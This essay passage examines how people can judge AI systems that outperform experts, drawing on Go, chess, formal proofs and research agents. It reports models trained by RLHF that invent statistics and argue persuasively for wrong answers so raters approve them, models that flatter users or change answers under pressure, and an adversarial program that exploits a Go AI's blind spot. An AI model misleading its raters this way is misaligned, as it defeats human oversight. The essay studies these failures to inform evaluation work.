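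Language models are less foreign than heptapods in one way, because they learned from human writing and people can understand their sentences. Whether they speak a practice language is disputed, as the arguments of Collins and Thorne show. But for people to gain interactional expertise by listening to them, their sentences would also have to come from the work. When a mirror designer asks a laser builder a question, the designer needs the answer to do the job, and a newcomer who listens hears the talk that practitioners use to get their work done. If machines coordinated their work in ordinary language and people could read along, a patient listener might become fluent in the same way.

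If machines instead coordinated in a form people could not follow, and wrote separate explanations for them, people would be more like civilians hearing about the war. The explanations might be accurate, but people would have nothing else to go on and could not compare them with what passed between the machines.

Collins also writes, in a footnote, that there seems to be no way to make non-living entities worthy of trust, and that trust is the key to developing knowledge. He leaves the argument for another paper. If he is right, people might understand everything the machines said without being able to learn whom to believe, which is the part of interactional expertise that matters most in a dispute. One could reply that a machine can earn trust through a record of being right, as a thermometer does, but that works better for results people can check than for judgments about which line of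 research is promising.

The loss might be smallest in hypernormal science, where Collins and Thorne already allow that machines could contribute. Researchers there argue little about methods, so there is less unwritten opinion for outsiders to miss. Collins and Thorne give molecular biology as an example, though many molecular biologists would probably disagree.

### When only records remain

If nobody practises a skill and nobody remembers it, people can only read about it. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte use Collins's division of tacit knowledge into three kinds, and what people could recover depends on which kind is missing. Relational tacit knowledge could have been written down, so a persistent reader might work it out again. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, which a lone person could in principle learn by imitating enough good performances. Film might preserve those performances, but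 a manual would not. On their account, collective tacit knowledge disappears when the group does.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear weapons, which many people think can never be uninvented. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they interviewed people who had worked in weapons laboratories. Designers told them that the computer programs that simulated explosions were only approximations, and that knowing how far to trust them took judgment. New designers learned that judgment by working with experienced ones and comparing predictions with test results. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, so the number of designers with test experience could only fall.

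MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. A later government could still make them but would have to reinvent much of the work. As evidence, they cited countries that had tried to copy a successful design. The Soviet Union got a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from spies but took four years after the war to test its own. Missing tacit knowledge was only part of the reason, because uranium shortages and war damage also slowed the project.

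An American experiment suggests the opposite. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. Its *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) records that they produced a credible design in about three years. But they never built it, and when they wanted to know how a test would turn out, experienced staff worked out the result for them. People with only records would have no practitioners to correct them in this way.

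Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, and a plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government needed more to refurbish the warheads, it found that much of the knowledge of how to make it had been lost. The Government Accountability Office (2009) reported in *Nuclear Weapons* that the agency responsible had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Problems making Fogbank cost an extra $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

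Fogbank was also hard to make for a reason that no retired worker could have explained. According to *Fogbank* (2009), an article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, the new material did not behave properly even after the engineers had reconstructed the process. They eventually found that the original raw material had contained an impurity that the product needed and that modern cleaning removed. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that their process depended on it, much as scientists copied the position of a laser's capacitor without knowing that it mattered. So the delay shows how badly a practice can suffer when its workers leave, but not that talking to them would have been enough.

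Blacksmiths had a similar problem with Damascus steel, used in old Middle Eastern blades with a wavy surface pattern. The skill of making these blades had died out by the nineteenth century. In *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades* (1998), the metallurgist John Verhoeven, the bladesmith Alfred Pendray and a colleague showed that the pattern depended on trace elements such as vanadium. They suggested that the old smiths may have lost the skill when their ore supply changed. Verhoeven and Pendray had surviving blades to analyse as well as descriptions to read, and Pendray already knew how to forge steel.

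Reviving a practice from writing alone also draws on living skill. The historian Pamela Smith's Making and Knowing Project at Columbia University reconstructed recipes for casting metal and making pigments from a late sixteenth-century French manuscript, and published an edition of the manuscript in 2020. The students who tried the recipes had to work out what the writer had left unsaid. They were starting a new practice from old instructions, but they had help from present-day sculptors and conservators, who had learned from other people and could tell them when a mould was about to fail. Records of a practice would be harder to use if the neighbouring crafts had died out as well.

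## How human experts judge stronger machines in chess, Go and mathematics

Machines now beat every human player at chess and Go, and in 2026 they began to solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. People still work in all three fields, so the experts among them have some practice in judging work better than their own.

### What strong players can say about a machine's move

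In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked so odd that professional commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and took the match four games to one, and professionals came to admire the move.

Strong players can sometimes judge a program's move without waiting for the result of the game. A chess grandmaster who distrusts a move can try the obvious reply and see how the program answers. If the answer is a short combination that wins a piece, which is easier to check than to find, the grandmaster knows why the move works and no longer has to trust the program.

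Other moves have no such short explanation. A program may rate one quiet move a fifth of a pawn better than another after searching millions of later positions. The grandmaster can use what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise to say what the move seems to be for, such as giving a bishop more room, and can test that idea by altering the position and running the program again. But the grandmaster trusts the fifth-of-a-pawn difference because of the program's record of winning games.

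### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

Players can also learn things from machines that nobody has put into words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers for positions in lines of play the program chose with those for positions in lines it rejected, looking for patterns that distinguished the two.

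The researchers kept a pattern only if it passed two tests. A weaker version of AlphaZero had to improve after training on positions that showed the pattern, and the pattern had to be characteristic of AlphaZero's games but not of human games. Four top grandmasters then solved some of these positions unaided, studied others alongside AlphaZero's moves, and solved a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first.

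The study had only four players, and some of their gain may have come from practice with unusual positions. A comparison group that solved the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves would have shown how much. The grandmasters also scored by finding the move AlphaZero chose, so the study shows that they got better at choosing the moves the program would choose. The evidence that this is a better way to play is again AlphaZero's results. Still, the grandmasters learned the ideas from examples, as an apprentice does, and needed years of chess experience to do so.

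Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's own choice, and treated a smaller gap as a sign of a better decision. The quality of decisions changed little for decades and then rose after AlphaGo's victories. Professionals also tried new moves more often, and these were better than earlier new moves.

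The researchers suggest that the programs prompted players to drop traditional strategies and explore new ones. But because they used a program to judge play, a player could score well by memorising the openings it rated highly, without understanding them. Memorising helps less later in the game, when positions rarely repeat, so improvement there would be better evidence of understanding.

### The blind spot in Go programs

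Players who trust a program because it wins have evidence only about the kind of games it has won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program built only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

The trick is simple enough for a person to use. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it. The attacker places a small group, lures the program into surrounding it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, used this trick to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, with each using 100,000 steps of search per move. Top professionals normally cannot beat either program at that setting.

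The same researcher won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. In one of them, the researcher had loosely surrounded the ring by move 133. At move 189 the ring still had several liberties but could no longer escape, and the researcher captured it at about move 237.

This is downward discrimination by a weaker player against a stronger one, and it is possible because some things that are easy for a person are hard for the program. An expert can see that a surrounded ring of stones is in danger, while KataGo, which rarely loses to anyone, plays on as if it were safe. But another program found this weakness, not human experts studying KataGo's games. People then understood the method and copied it.

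Repairing the weakness has proved difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tom Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions with such rings, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. These stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 78 to 91 per cent of their games, mostly with new versions of the ring. A program's record in ordinary games is therefore good evidence of how it will play in other ordinary games, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle positions an opponent has designed to confuse it.

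### What a proof checker settles

A bad move in Go can lose the game, but an error in a proof may go unnoticed for years, so mathematicians have traditionally relied on reading one another's arguments to find mistakes. A program called a proof checker can now do part of that work, if someone first writes the argument as a formal proof.

The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems. People used to translate ordinary proofs into formal ones by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that translating the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems now do it quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last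 Theorem that its system had generated in 11 days.

Lean has had bugs, but whether it accepts a proof depends on a small section of its code, the kernel. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

Buggy kernels are not the main worry with formal proofs written by AI. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, the advice is to ask four questions before believing such a claim. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib have since applied them as follows:

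1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some other one?
4. Do independent checkers accept the proof?

Computers can do nearly all the work on the last three, but the first needs someone who can read Lean and knows the mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because it allows a, b and c to be 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That slip is harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that made a theorem too easy to prove would be worse, because Lean would accept the proof.

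Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's formal statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

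### Two claims about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that a smooth flow can break down. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents reached the solution after 88 hours and took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

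Few mathematicians think the AI's proof is wrong, because its Lean code compiled, but they have had much more trouble learning anything from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, complains that the 166-page paper does not explain which parts matter and which are routine, though he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper.

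Specialists also had to judge which version of the problem OpenAI had solved. Its result covers two of the Clay Institute's official versions, which allow a smooth outside force to push on the fluid. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the stronger result.

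The newer claim has less support so far. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported on 25 November that the proof depends on a numerical certificate the team had not yet released, and that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that its formal statement matches the real problem. Both papers concern the same equations and came with Lean code, so a reader could not have told from the presence of the code alone that one claim had more support than the other.

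### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Around 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI acknowledged that results without Lean code might contain errors, and withdrew three of those papers because of a sign error.

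Lean code attached to a paper did not always prove the paper's claims. Buzzard counts about 38 of 290 theorems for which the code does not state the main result. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard wrote on 12 November that for many of the papers nobody had yet worked through all four questions, though he had no reason to expect failures.

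In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the AI blogger thezvi argues that the verification must be pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found more by now. Anyone can follow this reasoning, which also makes the Soviet Union's silence good evidence for the Moon landing. It is weaker here, because rivals can expose a mistake only if they can read the papers. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said "it would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

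Other readers found explanations that made no sense and results that had already been published, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*. A proof checker cannot catch the second fault, because it accepts old theorems as well as new ones. OpenAI had mistaken published results for new ones a year earlier, when one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected the claim, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

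Judging whether a result is new and important requires knowledge of the field. Steven Strogatz, an applied mathematician, was amazed by a result that lowered the exponent in the theoretical limit on the number of steps needed to multiply large tables of numbers from about 2.37 to 2.25. Nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice, so for now only specialists can judge its importance.

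Some mathematicians reject OpenAI's whole release. The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called it a demonstration of power and not of scholarship. The association objects to how OpenAI does mathematics, so its objection would stand even if Lean verified every proof.

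### A proof that arrived before its explanation

The clearest case of a correct proof that nobody understood is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude and released on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. He said that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

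The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

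Only vetting the statement required much number theory. The rest took skill with Lean and access to large computers. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes running similar checks on OpenAI's October proofs without understanding any of them. Maynard, a number theorist, told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99 per cent certain Alpöge's proof was correct. He can hardly have based that figure on reading 17 million lines, so he too was mostly trusting the checkers and the people who ran them.

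Mathematicians wanted a proof mainly to learn why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and to learn that they had to start again from the code. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut the code to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page account with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the proof to thirteen hypotheses that it does not yet prove. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer reconstructions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. Both also relied heavily on AI, and no independent person had fully reviewed either.

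MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that on 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, posted a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which sets out the central mechanism. Choosing what to keep in six pages takes traditional contributory expertise. Lean can confirm that a shortened proof is still valid, but it can't identify which step a number theorist will find illuminating.

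The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from before the AI era.

Mathematicians are still reading a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. The checkers accepted Alpöge's 17 million lines in a day, but Masullo's readers have to follow his argument themselves. By the time they can say whether it is right, they will probably understand it.

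## Which kinds of judgment humans could keep toward AI that outperforms every practitioner

Most expert work can't be checked as directly as a chess game, which has a clear result, or a proof, which a proof checker accepts or rejects. An audit or a treatment plan can look sound for years before anyone learns otherwise, so people judge the experts behind it. Each ability they use to do this depends on some feature of the experts, such as a reputation among colleagues or visible mistakes, that an AI system that outperforms every practitioner may lack.

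In some fields it is unclear what outperforming every practitioner would mean. Collins and Thorne give the example of the science of Covid lockdowns. Its conclusions depend on whether people will obey restrictions and on how much lost schooling or income matters, and judgments about this vary with people's moral codes. What follows applies to fields where people can agree on what a better answer would be.

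### Fluency in the field's talk

If Collins and Evans are right that interactional expertise is parasitic on practice, it lasts only while some people still do the work and talk about it. As long as they do, a fluent outsider can understand the questions, know which earlier answers failed and notice when a new answer misses the point.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how people who have worked on a question themselves can judge an AI's answer to it. The experiment used the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 was given each question, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other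 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The authors saw that the agents had started with ideas much like their own, then given up the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial data. A reader new to the question could easily have mistaken those tests for a thorough search. The grading was not blind, and the authors may have preferred their own approach. They were also contributory experts, so the result doesn't show that someone who could discuss the field fluently but not do the research would have judged as well.

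In this experiment the humans still outperformed the AI. An AI that outperformed them might reach its answer in a way that nobody in the field had ever discussed. Fluency would still help a person understand the question, but it would help much less with the answer.

AI that outperforms every practitioner might also change who makes technical decisions. Collins and colleagues think people with only interactional expertise will rarely get a say in these decisions, because somebody has to be accountable for them. If no human practitioner can judge the AI's answer, accountability becomes a weaker reason to leave the decision to practitioners. People with only interactional expertise might then be the best-informed people available, even though they know no more than before.

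### The expert's manner

Everyday discrimination works, when it does, because people's manner is somewhat connected to what they believe. For example, a witness who changes their story under questioning may have invented it.

The same test works poorly on a language model. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking a model "Are you sure?" changes its answer in 4 to 11 per cent of cases, although the question contains no new information. This may be because training has led models to treat a request to reconsider as a sign of error. A change of answer would still be a useful sign if models abandoned wrong answers much more often than right ones, but the paper warns that a model may yield to a person who is mistaken.

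A calm and consistent manner isn't reassuring either, because developers train models to produce answers that people like. Anyone can still apply ordinary reasoning about people to the company that developed the model, by asking what the company gains from a claim and which rivals would like to disprove it.

### Access to the work

Local discrimination depends on knowing how someone did the work, and whistle-blowers show that a person can know this without being able to do the work. An employee who learned that a company had tested a model on questions from its training data could expose this without being able to answer any of the questions. People could therefore keep this kind of judgment however good AI becomes, provided they can find out the facts.

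AI systems can leave better records than human experts do. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw exchanges between the agents and the model, along with all the code the agents had saved. They could see when each agent dropped an idea, and they found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. Few laboratories could provide such a complete record of a scientist's week. Outsiders will benefit only if developers release the records and people can follow them.

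### Reputation among colleagues

Domain-specific discrimination needs a group whose members work together and remember one another's failures. Some of the criteria that gravitational wave physicists used, such as a history of failures, could apply to an AI, but others, such as personality or nationality, could not. Experience of working with an AI might help people judge it, but developers often replace models, and the new one may fail in different ways. Agreement among a thousand copies of one model also counts as roughly one opinion.

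People can still learn which AI tools to discount. The agents in the 2026 experiment sent their drafts to several AI reviewers. One of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised heavily. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that it was lenient, but both agents cited its approval in their final reports as important context.

The researchers could reach this conclusion because the papers were plainly bad. If the papers had been too advanced for them to assess, they could not have known whether the reviewer that disagreed was too lenient or was the only one that understood the work.

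### Connoisseurship as a way of training AI

Developers have built connoisseurship into the manufacture of language models, by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People look at a model's answers and rate them, or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings.
3. They adjust the first model until its answers score highly with the reward model.

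The rater is like a householder who cannot see whether there is a waterproof layer behind new tiles. A tiler may put the layer in anyway, out of pride or fear of complaints, but one who learned the trade entirely from householders' first impressions would have no reason to.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Thirty-five raters judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Raters received a bonus for correct judgments and did not know whether they were judging the model's work from before or after training.

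Training increased raters' approval of the answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the answers more correct. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before training | After | Wrong answers that raters approved, before training | After |
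|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, reward model built from general preferences | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The trained models invented statistics, quoted selectively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. The raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless.

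Even before training, the raters of the reading task were wrong over 40 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which is too long to read carefully in three minutes, so the raters must have relied heavily on the argument they were judging.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem when they reran part of the experiment for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The trained model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98 per cent of its answers. They then read the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story at all. Under these conditions, training could only teach the model to sound right.

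They repeated the general-preferences setting with a newer model that was asked to reason first, and gave both models the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the stories again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, but found that the code had also cut off around a third of the programming problems.

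Wen replied that the team had deliberately kept the story from the reward model, because judges in earlier work had not had all of it either. Even so, the 2024 figures are weak evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people, though they remain decent evidence about the raters, who approved most of the wrong answers from a model that had learned only to persuade. The strange run of As and Bs was visible to someone who had not read any of the stories, and the rest of the flaw was found by inspecting how the work was done, which is local discrimination.

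Chandna and colleagues accept the general worry, and say that optimising for user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. The best-known case is probably the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to excessive flattery, and cites an analysis of Anthropic's rating data in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In an experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), evaluators gave the top mark to far more of a model's answers after RLHF, over 80 per cent, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading talk also became more common.

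### Readers and professionals as judges

Better-trained raters should be harder to fool, and one study tested this with fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people who had or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing, and several AI models, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 of the trained writers and 516 general readers with a college education compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The trained writers never judged their own work.

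Some of the AI passages came from ordinary models given instructions and examples. Others came from versions of ChatGPT that the researchers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on one author's complete works. The table shows roughly how often readers chose the AI passage. Its first column of figures was converted from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers | What they judged | Ordinary model | Fine-tuned model |
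|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Likeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Likeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

The trained writers had an ability that the general readers lacked. They agreed with one another moderately well about quality (0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), whereas the general readers barely agreed (0.08). But the trained writers had marked the ordinary models down partly for a recognisable AI manner, including clichés. A commercial detector flagged 97 per cent of the ordinary models' passages and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Once fine-tuning had removed that manner, the trained writers preferred the AI too, and they agreed with one another more (0.67), so they were not guessing.

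Quality in fiction is largely a matter of what good readers prefer, so the experts may have chosen the better passage, and the result doesn't show that they failed. It is more worrying for work with hidden faults, because it suggests that experts can rely on surface signs of machine writing that developers know how to remove.

Professional work is closer to that case. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI project, collected tasks from 44 occupations that took an experienced professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by an AI and a human. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

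The work was unlabeled, but graders could sometimes have guessed its source because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders spent a little over an hour on each comparison, which is a serious effort but far less time than redoing the work would take. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting and scored higher overall than GPT-5, which did especially well on accuracy, so presentation evidently counted for a good deal in the grading.

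Two professionals who graded the same comparison agreed 71 per cent of the time. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that each grader is right with probability p, independently of the other. Then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

which gives p ≈ 0.82. If graders tend to make the same mistakes, they could agree this often and be right less often. So a single professional may pick the worse piece of work at least one time in five or six, even among tasks that the profession can do.

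The comparison with a human's work also stops being useful once the AI nearly always wins. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest comparing against a strong model's work instead. Professionals would then compare two pieces of work that nobody in their occupation could have produced, the same situation in which the judge in the 100-problem test could no longer rank the candidates. The tasks also leave out work that requires extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, so a high score does not mean a model outperforms professionals at their whole job.

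### Mistakes that show

Downward discrimination still works on AI in open-ended research. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who graded the agents' papers, objected to a "proof by example": the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which takes no expertise to notice.

As AI improves, mistakes like these should become rarer, and people will have nothing to apply this ability to unless they can see the remaining mistakes or check answers more easily than find them. Go programs can make visible mistakes, and formal proofs can be easier to check than to find, but neither condition is guaranteed in medicine or economics.

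Where no check exists, people can still notice that they disagree with the AI. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time and the best human 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 23 per cent of questions, and on those the chance that the AI is wrong is

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.17

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, a human expert does so 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is wrong rises from 5 to 17 per cent, so the expert can help detect the AI's errors despite being less accurate. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, disagreement raises the chance only from 1 to about 4 per cent, and someone who checks will usually find nothing wrong. Disagreement is an even weaker sign of error if the AI learned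 its mistakes from human writing, because the human and the AI will then often be wrong together.

### Knowledge carried over from another field

The two kinds of referred expertise have different prospects. Technical referred expertise, which applies a method from one field to another, survives as long as the AI uses methods that people know. David Africa, the other author who graded the agents' work, complained that its main personality traits looked hand-picked and that one of its measures might be circular. A statistician from another field could have raised the same objections after learning enough about the subject.

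Referred discrimination, by contrast, rests on how scientists behave, and an AI may behave differently. Scientists tend to oversell their own ideas and underestimate the time they need. The agents in the 2026 experiment did the reverse. They began with attractive claims and gave them up in favour of negative results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, so a manager who doubled its time estimate would have made the estimate worse. Both finished with more than half of their credit for the model unspent, although their papers did not meet their own standard.

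People who work with AI can learn its habits, but what they know is still patchy. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators, who worked on AI research, evaluation or policy, what they expected. Ten correctly predicted that the agents would take shortcuts. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, but the agents solved nearly every engineering problem. Knowledge of one model's habits may also stop being useful when a new model replaces it, whereas a manager's knowledge of particle physicists stays useful for decades.

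The table sets out what each ability needs and what would become of it.

| Ability | Condition | Prospect if AI outperforms everyone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactional expertise | Talk that comes from doing the work | Good for understanding questions, weak for judging answers reached by unfamiliar routes | Authors recognised the ideas that agents had dropped too soon (Kirgis and colleagues) |
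| Everyday discrimination | A manner connected with belief | Poor toward the AI, unchanged toward its developer | "Are you sure?" changes 4 to 11 per cent of answers |
| Local discrimination | Access to how the work was done | Good where records are open and readable | Code revealed the flaw in an RLHF experiment (Chandna and colleagues) |
| Domain-specific discrimination | Colleagues with shared experience and memories of failure | Poor, except for tools that people can test on work they understand | Researchers spotted a lenient AI reviewer (Kirgis and colleagues) |
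| Technical connoisseurship | Quality that shows in the product | Good for matters of taste, poor for hidden faults | Trained writers came to prefer AI passages (Chakrabarty and colleagues), and hurried raters approved wrong answers (Wen and colleagues) |
| Downward discrimination | Visible mistakes, or answers that are easier to check than to find | Lost where neither holds, apart from a weak alarm when people disagree | Authors caught faulty reasoning in agents that were still weaker than they were (Kirgis and colleagues) |
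| Technical referred expertise | Shared methods, and fluency in the new field | Good while the AI uses methods that people know | Objections to the choice of traits and measures (Kirgis and colleagues) |
| Referred discrimination | Experts who behave like those one has managed | Poor at first, and people may have to relearn it for each model | Mixed predictions from twelve collaborators (Kirgis and colleagues) |

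### Weaker AI as a checker

One reply to this rather gloomy table is that people could check a superior AI with the help of a weaker AI that they have good reason to trust, which could point out possible mistakes or give a verdict. Wen and colleagues list several versions, in which an assistant splits the task into parts, writes tests, criticises the answer or debates it with another model. They wrote in 2024 that researchers had seldom tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

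Suppose 50 of an AI's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a checking tool flags 80 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones. It flags 135 answers, of which 40 are wrong. Someone who can follow its objections then has 135 answers to examine instead of 1,000, and only about 1 per cent of the unflagged answers are wrong. A tool that flagged right and wrong answers equally often would be no help.

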